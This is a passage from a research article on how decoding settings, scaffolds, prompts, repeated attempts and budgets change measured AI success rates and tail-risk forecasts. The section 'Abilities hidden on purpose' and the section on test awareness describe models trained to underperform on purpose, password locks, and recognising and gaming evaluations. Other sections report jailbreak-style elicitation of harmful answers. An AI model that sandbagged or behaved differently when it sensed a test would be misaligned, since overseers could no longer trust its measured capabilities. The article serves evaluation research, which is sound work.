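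Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the sharpened distribution directly. The results varied by model, and Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short answers, because shorter texts tend to have higher probabilities. Scores also depend on the setup, even with ordinary sampling. Talwar and colleagues report 39.0% for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, whereas Karan and Du report 49.8%. Talwar and colleagues capped answers at 1,564 tokens and Karan and Du at 3,072, which may explain some of the gap.

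Whichever explanation is right, the same weights can score 25 points higher without further training, so a low score under ordinary sampling is poor evidence that the model can't do the task. But sharpening only helps where the model already favors the right answer. In the five-choice task it favors wrong answers, and sharpening whole runs with α = 4 would cut the success probability to around 10^-40.

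Dorman, Gillman and colleagues study rare outputs with transition path sampling, a technique from physics, and note that Karan and Du's procedure is directly analogous to it. An evaluator who builds such a sampler to estimate a tiny probability has therefore also built much of what is needed to raise scores.

### Who can change the settings

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that changing only the decoding settings could lead openly released models to answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Many commercial interfaces now withhold these settings. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* cautions that parameter support differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models*, a user who requested a temperature of 0.2 quotes the resulting error message, which says that the model supports only the default value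 of 1. According to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a table compiled by users on the same forum, GPT-5.2 does accept temperature and top-p when its reasoning effort is set to "none".

Anthropic has similar restrictions on some models. According to the *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), requests that set temperature, top-p or top-k can fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026. A November entry implies that the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts non-default values. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores the three settings for Claude Opus 4.7 instead of returning an error. An evaluator who tried a range of temperatures on Opus 4.7 through OpenRouter would sample the same distribution every time, and could wrongly conclude that temperature doesn't matter.

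These limits also affect comparisons between models. *AdaPlanBench* had to run the GPT-5 series at its default temperature of 1 but ran its other models at 0. In *Artificial Phantasia* (2025), a study of mental imagery in language models, the interfaces fixed the temperature at 1.0 for the Claude and OpenAI reasoning models, while the researchers set Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.1. They later tested Gemini 3 Pro at 0.1, 0.55 and 1.0 and found no significant difference.

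Fixing the temperature shrinks S, the class of setups that an inability claim has to cover. If outside users can reach the five-choice agent only at T = 1 with no cutoff, its success probability for them is 8.2 × 10^-11 unless they change something else, such as the prompt. Anyone who holds the weights can also use T = 3 with a top-p cutoff of 0.95 and succeed once in 5,600 runs. They can also run Karan and Du's procedure, which has to restart the model from a partly written answer, whereas Claude Haiku 5.5's interface can reject requests that supply the beginning of the model's answer.

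An inability claim about a model with public weights therefore has to cover every decoding setting. An outside evaluator who works through a restricted interface can't test those settings, so the company has to run the tests itself or give the evaluator more access than its customers have.

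## Prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning: how much success rates have been seen to change

Even where a company fixes the temperature, a user can still write a different prompt. Suppose a new prompt for the five-choice task raises the chance of a correct pick from 0.01 to 0.5 at two of the five points and changes nothing else. Leaving aside the routine tokens, the success probability becomes

0.5² × 0.01³ = 2.5 × 10^-7,

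which is 2,500 times the original 10^-10.

The success probability rises 2,500-fold whichever two picks improve, but whether an evaluator would notice depends on which two they are. If they are the first two, the agent gets through both in a quarter of its runs, up from one in 10,000, and twenty transcripts are enough to see the difference. If they are the last two, only one run in a million gets as far as the fourth pick under either prompt. The two setups would then look the same in any sample of practical size, and their KL divergence is about 2.4 × 10^-6 nats.

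Researchers have measured how much changes to prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning affect success rates on real tasks, mostly by varying one part of the setup at a time. Some changes had no detectable effect, while others moved the success rate across most of the range from 0% to 100%.

### What the scaffold lets the model remember

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. Its score compares the number of actions an AI needs with the number people need, so it measures efficiency rather than the probability of success. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds at six levels of reasoning effort (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between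 requests and compacts long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline comparison is between the best score under each harness, 62.7% for Standard and 99.9% for the adapter, but those two runs also differ in reasoning effort. Switching from the Standard harness to the adapter raises the score by 36 points when both runs use maximum effort, and by 80 points when both use low effort. Reasoning effort changes the score by 45 points under the Standard harness but by only 3 under the adapter, so its effect under one harness is a poor estimate of its effect under the other.

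Press coverage also mixed up the model and the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% set a Provider Adapter score against a Standard one, and admits that TNW's own launch story did the same. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

OpenAI had already tested the same two features on GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When the harness kept the reasoning and compacted long histories instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its output tokens fell to about a sixth. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores,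 but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support this result. Developers can switch on both features in OpenAI's API, so the better harness belongs in S.

### Scaffolds for coding and other agent tasks

On coding tasks, success rates often differ little between competent scaffolds. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three open-weight models on 642 repair tasks from real software projects, using three scaffolds. Mini-swe-agent gives the model a single command-line tool and kills any command after 30 seconds, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

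| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The scaffold made almost no difference for the two stronger models, but Inkling failed on nearly twice as many tasks with Pi as with OpenCode. All three models score close to the maximum, and a scaffold can't add much to a score of 96%.

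METR reached a similar result on longer tasks. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models perform better than METR's general ones, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again, while Triframe has copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before one is taken. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of resampled versions of the data. With GPT-5, Codex gave a longer one than Triframe in 14.5% of them. Neither difference was statistically significant. The author, a METR staff member, notes that METR's versions of Claude Code and Codex were still rough, and that both scaffolds normally work with a person checking in, which the tests did not allow.

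Other comparisons found large gaps between scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) quotes figures from HAL, a public leaderboard for agents. When HAL replaced a scaffold called SWE-Agent with its own generalist one, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell from 68% to 34%, and that of GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort fell from 46% to 12%. The paper cautions that public scaffolds differ in many ways at once, so we can't tell from these figures which component caused the drops.

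*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, suggests that the spread in scores between scaffolds shrinks as models improve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with a scaffold of about 100 lines of code and 77.6% with a much richer one. The HAL figures are evidence against a general rule, because Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 are both much newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One explanation that fits most of these results is that the choice of scaffold matters most when a scaffold leaves out something the model depends on, such as its earlier reasoning, and matters little once every scaffold includes it.

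A more elaborate scaffold can also make a model perform worse. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on 58 chains of coding tasks, first with mini-swe-agent and then with three more elaborate scaffolds. Compared with mini-swe-agent, the elaborate scaffolds did clearly worse in five of the twelve combinations of model and scaffold, and clearly better in none. An evaluator who tries only the most elaborate scaffold may therefore underestimate a model.

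Two scaffolds can have similar average success rates but solve different tasks. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) ran the same 570 cases three times under each of two scaffolds and counted a case as solved if at least two runs succeeded. With the Qwen model, 75 cases were solved only under one scaffold and 59 only under the other, so the scaffolds disagreed on 134 cases even though their totals differed by only 16. Some of this disagreement is noise, because a case with a 50% success rate under both scaffolds would get different verdicts half the time. But *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which uses a statistical model to separate the sources of variation, estimates an 84% probability that, task by task, success varies more between scaffolds than between models.

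Dan and colleagues attribute only 0.3% of the variation in their results to the scaffold. That figure measures whether one scaffold is better on average across tasks. They made one attempt per task for each combination, so they couldn't distinguish an effect confined to a few tasks from chance. A claim that a model can't do something usually concerns one task, and a scaffold that leaves the average unchanged may still make that task far easier.

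### Rewording the prompt

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews studies of how wording affects accuracy. In a 2024 study it describes, the best prompt for Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points higher than the worst, which scored 9.4%. The larger models in that family were on average more accurate than the smaller ones but slightly more sensitive to wording. Another 2024 study, with 20 models and 39 tasks, found that paraphrasing changed which models scored higher.

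Later measurements on multiple-choice questions found smaller effects. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), 28 of 34 models did worse on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and one did better. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two models with seven billion parameters lost 6 to 10 points on reworded science questions. The models may have seen the original questions in training, in which case the drop would reflect memorization more than sensitivity to wording.

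The newest result comes from *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which gave four models 262 reworded scenarios and had them choose which of two things to deal with first. It detected no reliable shift in their choices, though the paper says other rewordings might still have an effect. Because this experiment measured a preference and the earlier ones measured correct answers, comparing them doesn't establish whether newer models are less sensitive to wording.

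All of these studies reworded a task without trying to improve performance on it. Rewording can lower a score by making a question unfamiliar, but it adds no strategy. The checking prompt in the five-choice task changes how the agent works, so paraphrase experiments give little information about prompts like it.

### Abilities hidden on purpose

When a prompt fails to raise a success rate, the model may lack the ability or the prompt may have failed to elicit it. To tell how often prompts fail to elicit an ability, researchers need a model whose ability they already know. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), by Greenblatt and colleagues, supplied the standard method, which is to train models to perform well only when the input contains a password. An evaluator without the password then tries to recover the ability, and the score with the password serves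 as the target. Fine-tuning reliably recovered the ability.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several techniques for recovering a model's hidden abilities. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both recover them, though only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, failed.

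Le and colleagues dispute the finding on steering. They take the average difference between the model's activations when it performs well and when it performs badly, and use it as a direction. They then set the activations' position along that direction to the value found when the model performs well, rather than pushing them along it by a fixed amount. On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this closed 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked scores on multiple-choice questions. The edit contains no information about any particular question, so in the terms used earlier it unlocks an ability rather than supplying one.

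In one model, Le and colleagues moved the activations gradually from the locked position to the unlocked one. Accuracy stayed at the locked level at first, rose steeply about 60% of the way along, and then levelled off. An evaluator who tried only the first third of that range would have seen no effect and might have concluded that steering does nothing.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the research organisation FAR.AI, and Anthropic, set a harder test. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team had to find those two. Cedar, a 70-billion-parameter model, was trained to imitate an 8-billion-parameter one unless a password appeared. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises that required tools. It did well if the description of its tools was indented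 by two spaces, which served as its password, and worse with the usual four.

The second team tried worked examples and sixteen system prompts. Cedar gained less from them than two honest models did, and some irrelevant prompts, such as Bible verses, raised honest models' scores. After 160 hours working with prompts, transcripts and probes of the models' activations, the team had correctly classified one of the five models. It was then allowed to train the models, and training on a single transcript of a stronger model solving one task was enough to restore Cedar's full performance.

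| Method | Study | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Taylor and colleagues | Unreliable; honest models often gained as much as the underperforming ones |
| Fine-tuning on one correct example of the same task | Taylor and colleagues | Full recovery in both underperforming models |
| Fine-tuning on a different task | Taylor and colleagues | Worked when the model underperformed broadly, failed when it did so on one kind of task |
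| Training the model to stop refusing | Taylor and colleagues | No recovery |
| Adding random noise | Le and colleagues | Failed on all eleven models |
| Setting activations to their unlocked position | Le and colleagues | 94% to 101% of the gap on all eleven |
| The same edit on a model trained to reroute its activations | Le and colleagues | No return to coherent text |

Fine-tuning sometimes did more than restore the ability that the password unlocked. Oak gained about 35 points on the hacking exercises after training on one example, while the password added only 13. Honest models also improved, by 10 points in one case. On noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100% because the training example gave them a winning sequence of moves and the opponent always played the same way.

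Recovery rates near 100% are encouraging, but the experimenters had hidden the abilities in ways that made them easy to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues note that experiments on locked models test only abilities that some prompt could bring out, and that abilities hidden for other reasons may depend on different internal computations. Taylor and colleagues add that abilities might be harder to recover from a model that underperformed because of its own goals.

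### AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments

Outside such experiments nobody knows the target score, and the quality of an elicitation effort depends on how the evaluators went about it. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that the institute uses for its own tests. Here are the main items in a natural working order, applied to the five-choice task:

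1. Establish a baseline. The evaluator measures the reference setup first, so that any gain has something to stand against.
2. Choose the type of analysis, for example a comparison between prompts of the chance of a correct pick.
3. Run a pilot study, to find out whether the planned number of runs can detect a difference of the expected size.
4. Guard against leakage and mismatched tasks. The evaluator tunes the prompt on other network layouts, so that it can't contain the five answers, and checks that those layouts resemble the one under test.
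5. Find and fix egregious failures. If the scaffold cuts off the end of the task description, the runs say nothing about the model.
6. Check that the agent has suitable tools and uses them properly.
7. Work through the prompting techniques that might help, including asking the model to reason step by step.
8. Report everything in a standard format, including the techniques that failed, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

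AISI's list of techniques also includes generating several answers and keeping the best, building a scaffold around the model, and having copies of the model criticise one another. AISI says such methods can improve performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. It also uses elicitation to represent attackers who vary in skill, expertise and computing power. Each type of attacker corresponds to a different class S.

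Such a checklist still needs a stopping rule, and METR proposed one in its 2024 guidelines. METR tells evaluators to read the failed runs and sort the causes. They should fix all "spurious" causes, such as refusals or a bug in the scaffold, even in the final test. If a cause looks like a real limit, such as faulty reasoning about a technical concept, they should try to remove it on practice tasks but leave it if it remains in the final test. Evaluators can stop once they have dealt with the five most important causes and only new kinds of failure are appearing. METR describes its advice as informed guesses and suggests testing the whole procedure on a password-locked model.

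Steps 1 to 3 are hard to carry out when the success probability is tiny. In 200 runs of the five-choice task, the reference prompt and the prompt that is 2,500 times better would both almost certainly produce no successes, so the evaluator has to score something more frequent. If the improvement came at the start, counting correct first picks would easily separate the prompts, with about 2 in 200 for the reference prompt and 100 in 200 for the better one. If it came at the last two choices, the evaluator would have to start runs from a saved state at the fourth choice, and would think of doing so only after guessing where the difficulty lies.

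### When the test itself changes behaviour

A prompt can also reveal to a model that it is being tested. Taylor and colleagues observe that current frontier models can recognise evaluations and behave differently in them. Le and colleagues trained a small model to answer wrongly whenever the prompt indicated an evaluation, using cues in varied wording. The model answered 85% of questions correctly without a cue, but only 4% with a cue in wording it had not seen in training. Guessing would give 25% on these four-option questions. The result shows how strong the effect can be when a model is trained for it, but does not measure how strong it is in ordinary models.

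The opposite mistake is also possible. METR found that GPT-5 in the Codex scaffold often ended its runs by offering further help, apparently treating the fully automatic process as a conversation with a user.

Cues that a session is a test are part of the setup, like the rest of the prompt and the environment. A success probability measured in a session that looks like a test applies to sessions that look like tests, and a real user's session is a different member of S. Rare-event estimators don't correct for this difference, because their estimates apply to the reference setup, including the cue. If the cue makes the model try less often, the estimate will be accurate for the reference setup but too low for sessions without the cue.

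### Below one in a million

Nearly all of these experiments measured success rates between 1% and 99%. A study with one attempt at each of 642 tasks, or three at each of 570, would record a task with a true success rate of 10^-6 as a failure under every scaffold, even if one scaffold raised that rate a thousandfold.

The nearest evidence from rarer events is Angell and colleagues' finding, mentioned earlier, that rewording a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. That result concerns single answers from models trained to refuse. A refusal can depend on the first few words of a reply, so a small change in the request's wording may remove most of the obstacle at once. The probability that an agent completes twenty difficult steps may not be as sensitive to wording.

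There is a simple argument for expecting large changes on long tasks too. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a task had five equally hard steps, GPT-5's rise from 12% to 46% on HAL's figures would correspond to roughly tripling the odds at each step. The same tripling has very different effects on the five-choice task, depending on where the agent starts:

| Chance of each correct pick | Whole task, before | Whole task, after tripling the odds at every pick | Ratio |
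|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 98% | 1.03 |
| 87% | 50% | 78% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 3.1% | 24% | 7.6 |
| 10% | 10^-5 | 9.8 × 10^-4 | 98 |
| 1% | 10^-10 | 2.2 × 10^-8 | 220 |

Longer tasks amplify the effect. An agent that must get twenty steps right, with a 32% chance at each, also has a success probability of about 10^-10. Tripling its odds at every step raises that to about 2 × 10^-5, roughly 190,000 times as high. An improvement that adds three points to an easy benchmark could therefore raise a tiny success probability by a very large factor.

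The argument assumes that one change helps at every step, which is doubtful. A better scaffold may help the agent read files without helping it make the one inference it keeps getting wrong. At a step where the model has no information about which action is right, no instruction about method will help. A gain at one step can also cause failures at another. In *From Evidence to Action*, switching the GLM model from its developer's scaffold to a general one reduced the rate of acting too early from 66% to 29% on one group of cases. But the rate of failing to act at all rose from 1% to 37%, and the overall failure rate hardly changed.

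Rare-event estimators could test the argument directly. An evaluator would estimate the success probability of a task with several hard steps under two prompts or two scaffolds, then compare the ratio of the two estimates with the product of the changes measured at each step. Until someone does this on realistic agent tasks, it is reasonable to plan for a 2,500-fold change from a new prompt, but the experiments at ordinary success rates neither confirm nor rule out a change that large.

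## Repeated attempts, larger budgets and averages over prompts

A user who can't find a better prompt can still run the agent again. Call a series of n attempts a campaign. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the campaign produces at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n,

because (1 − p)^n is the probability that all n attempts fail. When np is well below 1, the result is close to np. For the five-choice task under the reference setup, a million attempts have about one chance in 10,000 of producing a success, and ten billion attempts have a 63% chance.

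METR's July 2026 note on measuring agents' ability describes how to calculate the cost of such a campaign using the cost-of-pass, a measure from a 2025 paper by Erol and colleagues. The cost-of-pass is the cost of one attempt divided by its probability of success, which equals the average amount spent to get one success. At ten cents an attempt, a success at the five-choice task costs on average a billion dollars with the reference prompt and $3.20 with the checking prompt, which succeeds once in 32 runs.

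### When the formula holds

The formula assumes independent attempts. At temperature 0 in a predictable environment, every run is identical, so a million attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. Memory makes repeated attempts more likely to succeed than the formula implies. The agent described earlier never repeats a wrong pick, so it is certain to succeed by its 496th submission.

The setup also has to stay the same. A real user reads the failed runs and changes the prompt, and every change gives a new p. Even feedback that an answer was wrong can change p. In the AISI study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), models could submit up to 999 answers within one run. In half of the runs, models learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other half they received only an acknowledgment. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set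 of expert-level questions from many fields, later submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and by 9.3 without. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the study found no significant difference.

Finally, someone or something has to recognise a success when it occurs. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) found that without an automatic checker, common ways of picking one answer from many, such as majority voting, stop improving after several hundred samples. Suppose a user makes a million attempts and has a checker that wrongly passes one failed run in 1,000. The checker passes about 1,000 failures, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that it also passes a real success. If the user can act on only one of these results, the chance that it is a real success is about 10^-7, a thousand times lower than the formula gives. The five-choice task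 needs no checker, because the agent either reaches the final machine or doesn't.

McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was right. When they scored only the first or the last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of their benchmarks.

### Four campaigns with the same average

Evaluators often report a success rate averaged over many prompts, and putting that average into the formula can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose that the agent succeeds 10% of the time with one prompt in 100 and never succeeds with the others. The mean success rate is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. The chance that 1,000 attempts produce a success depends on how many randomly chosen prompts they cover:

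| How the user spends 1,000 attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, once each | 63% |
| 100 prompts, 10 times each | 48% |
| 10 prompts, 100 times each | 9.6% |
| 1 prompt, 1,000 times | 1% |

Each of these campaigns produces one success on average. The last campaign, which retries a single prompt, produces about 100 successes if the prompt is good and none if it isn't, so 99 in 100 such campaigns fail completely. The formula 1 − 0.999^1000 gives a 63% chance of at least one success, which is right only if every attempt uses a fresh prompt. An evaluator who keeps retrying one prompt learns only about that prompt. A user can search for a good prompt and keep using it, and one attempt in ten will then succeed. A claim that the AI can't do the task, if it covers these prompts, must therefore account for a success rate of at least 0.1, a hundred times the mean.

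In one real case, Angell and colleagues estimated the probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 gives a harmful answer when a user asks how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. The estimate was 5 × 10^-12 for the original wording and 1.5 × 10^-3 for the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings. If both are right, 10,000 attempts with the original wording have about one chance in 20 million of producing a harmful answer, while one attempt with each of the 25 rewordings has at least one chance in 670. The lower estimate may be far too low, for the reasons given earlier about importance sampling. The high estimates are more reliable, because direct sampling from the rewordings with the highest estimates did produce harmful answers sooner.

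An average over prompts also needs a stated population of prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that a search for failing prompts can find extreme failures without measuring how probable they are. Its method for models that an evaluator can only query starts by defining an explicit, reproducible distribution over prompts.

### Forecasting the worst query

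Jones and colleagues try to predict what happens when the number of queries grows from a small test set to a deployment. They work with each query's elicitation probability, its chance of drawing out the behaviour on one try. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. The highest value among n deployment queries should lie near Q(n), so they estimate Q(n) for an n much larger than the test set, in five steps:

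1. Measure the elicitation probability pᵢ of each query in the test set.
2. Convert it to a score, ψᵢ = −ln(−ln pᵢ), which rises as pᵢ rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and, for each, estimate the fraction S of queries that score higher.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where a is negative.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, read off the score there, and convert it back to a probability.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives conditions under which the top scores should fall on such a line. If they do, −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest 1% of test queries have elicitation probabilities above 10^-8, and the riskiest 0.1% have probabilities above 10^-6. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. Extending the line gives a threshold of 10^-4.5 for the riskiest one in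 10,000 queries, 10^-3.4 for the riskiest one in 100,000, and 10^-2.5, or about 0.3%, for the riskiest one in a million.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

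Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a keyword. Their forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

All of this assumes that deployment queries come from the same population as the test queries. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but did not study what happens when it fails, and they note that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. One of their experiments, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku to write queries, shows that the choice of population matters even when the model under test stays the same. In one example, Sonnet's queries reached higher elicitation probabilities, which also rose faster as the number of queries grew. Haiku was cheaper,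 though, so the best use of the budget was to buy ten times as many queries from it, as the forecast correctly predicted. Across 223 such choices, the forecasts picked the better writer 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more frequent winner.

### Forecasts that come out too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, retested the method on real users' prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They scored each prompt by the probability that the model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050, only about eight times as many, and the result was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

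They traced the error to several sources. The ten highest test scores vary by chance, which on average pushes the forecast up. The true tail may also curve away from the straight line, and if scores rise faster than the line, the forecast is too low. The most serious problem is that deployment may contain a kind of query so rare that the test set has none, in which case the line describes only the common kinds. In the example with one good prompt in 100, a test set of 50 prompts has a 61% chance of containing no good prompt. Every measured elicitation probability would then be zero, and the data would give no sign of the 10% success rate. Schwarzer and Niekum conclude that a forecaster that sees only common inputs cannot predict scores on rare ones if the common scores carry little information about them.

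They also tested a shift between populations, using a game in which users try to extract a secret password from a model. When the test prompts came only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They prove that, however small the KL divergence between two populations of queries, their worst cases can differ by any amount at a large enough deployment, which agrees with the worst-case bounds described earlier.

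Their remedy is to fine-tune the model until the forecast becomes accurate, which cut the squared error in the password game by a factor of about 60. The improved forecast applies only to the fine-tuned weights, and the original model's tail is still poorly predicted.

Angell and colleagues report better agreement. They randomly split 7,725 reworded harmful requests into a test set (30%) and a deployment set (70%). They estimated each elicitation probability with importance sampling, so they did not need a fixed sentence as a stand-in. The test set predicted well how likely the worst deployment query was to exceed a given threshold. But each request had 25 rewordings and the split was random, so nearly every request appeared in both sets. The design therefore ensured that the two sets came from the same population, as the method assumes.

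### Why average success climbs slowly

A benchmark average can also mislead when the evaluator keeps the prompts fixed and the tasks differ. Brown and colleagues gave models k independent attempts at each problem in a set, and measured the share of problems solved at least once. This share kept rising over four orders of magnitude in k, and they described it with the power law

−ln(average success rate) ≈ a k^(−b),

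where a and b are constants for each model and set of problems. Hughes and colleagues found the same pattern for repeated attempts to get models to break their safety rules. The pattern is odd, because the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k implies that the failure rate on any one problem falls exponentially, which is much faster.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the discrepancy using data from both studies. On individual mathematics problems and individual harmful prompts, the failure rate did fall exponentially. The power law appears only in the average, because a few tasks have extremely low success rates. The effect is easy to reproduce with an invented set that contains equal numbers of three kinds of problem:

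| Attempts per problem | Problems with p = 10^-1 | Problems with p = 10^-3 | Problems with p = 10^-5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 1.0% | 0.01% | 22% |
| 100 | 100% | 9.5% | 0.1% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 1.0% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 9.5% | 70% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% |

The average success rate rises 14 to 18 percentage points with every tenfold increase in attempts, although each kind of problem goes from almost never solved to almost always solved over about two such increases. METR's note cites a real example of a similarly gradual rise. AlphaCode, a programming system, solved close to 0% of problems on the first try, over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million.

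Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of single-attempt success rates near zero behaves like p^(b − 1). The smaller b is, the more problems have success rates near zero. This also explains why attacks on Meta's Llama 3 8B model were an exception and succeeded faster than any power law. Every harmful prompt worked within the sampling budget, so the set had no nearly impossible prompts to slow the average down.

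The average curve therefore can't predict the outcome of a campaign on one task. In the invented set, the average rises from 55% to 70% with ten times as many attempts. For an evaluator who has failed 1,000 times on one problem, the next 9,000 attempts are almost certain to include a success if that problem has p = 10^-3, but have only about a 9% chance of one if it has p = 10^-5. The 1,000 failures make the second case more likely, at about 73%, but don't rule out the first. The curve also can't establish how small the smallest success rates are. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to the number of successes on each problem, including the problems with none. The data show how many problems lie below the resolution of the sample, but the estimate of how far below depends entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution.

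The number of attempts can change which model looks safer. Angell and colleagues compared a single greedy answer to each of 313 harmful requests with 10,000 sampled answers to each. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests with greedy decoding and gave at least one to 74.0% with repeated sampling. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but to more after 1,000 samples per request.

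### Success as a function of budget

METR's note treats an agent's score as a function s(x) of expenditure x, which can stand for money, tokens or time. If the score is the probability of completing a task, then p is one point on this curve, at the budget written in the setup's record. For independent attempts that cost c each, the curve is

s(x) = 1 − (1 − p)^(x/c).

The probability of success grows differently with the token budget for a single long attempt than for repeated attempts. In the five-choice task, most runs end at the first pick, after about 2,000 tokens, so two billion tokens allow roughly a million attempts, with a combined 1 in 10,000 chance of a success. One attempt with a limit of two billion tokens still succeeds with probability 10^-10, because the first wrong pick ends it. A long attempt would do better on other tasks, such as those where the agent needs hours of work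 before it can test an idea. According to the note, an agent may also work differently if it expects to have a week rather than a day.

McFadyen and colleagues measured such curves with token limits 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. When a run grew too long for the model to read in full, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. The gains below are averages over six models:

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Extended limit (tokens) | Gain in points |
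|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath gain varied widely between models, and the test used only 12 problems. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, so a small fixed budget may underestimate recent models more than older ones.

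In AISI's cybersecurity tests, too, most models were still improving at large token budgets. On The Last Ones, a simulated network attack with 32 steps, three of the five models were still gaining at the limit of 100 million tokens per run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, apparently because it was stuck, and so had Claude Mythos Preview, which was already completing most of the steps. On 71 shorter hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues caution that even a plateau may reflect their scaffold and rules rather than the model's limit.

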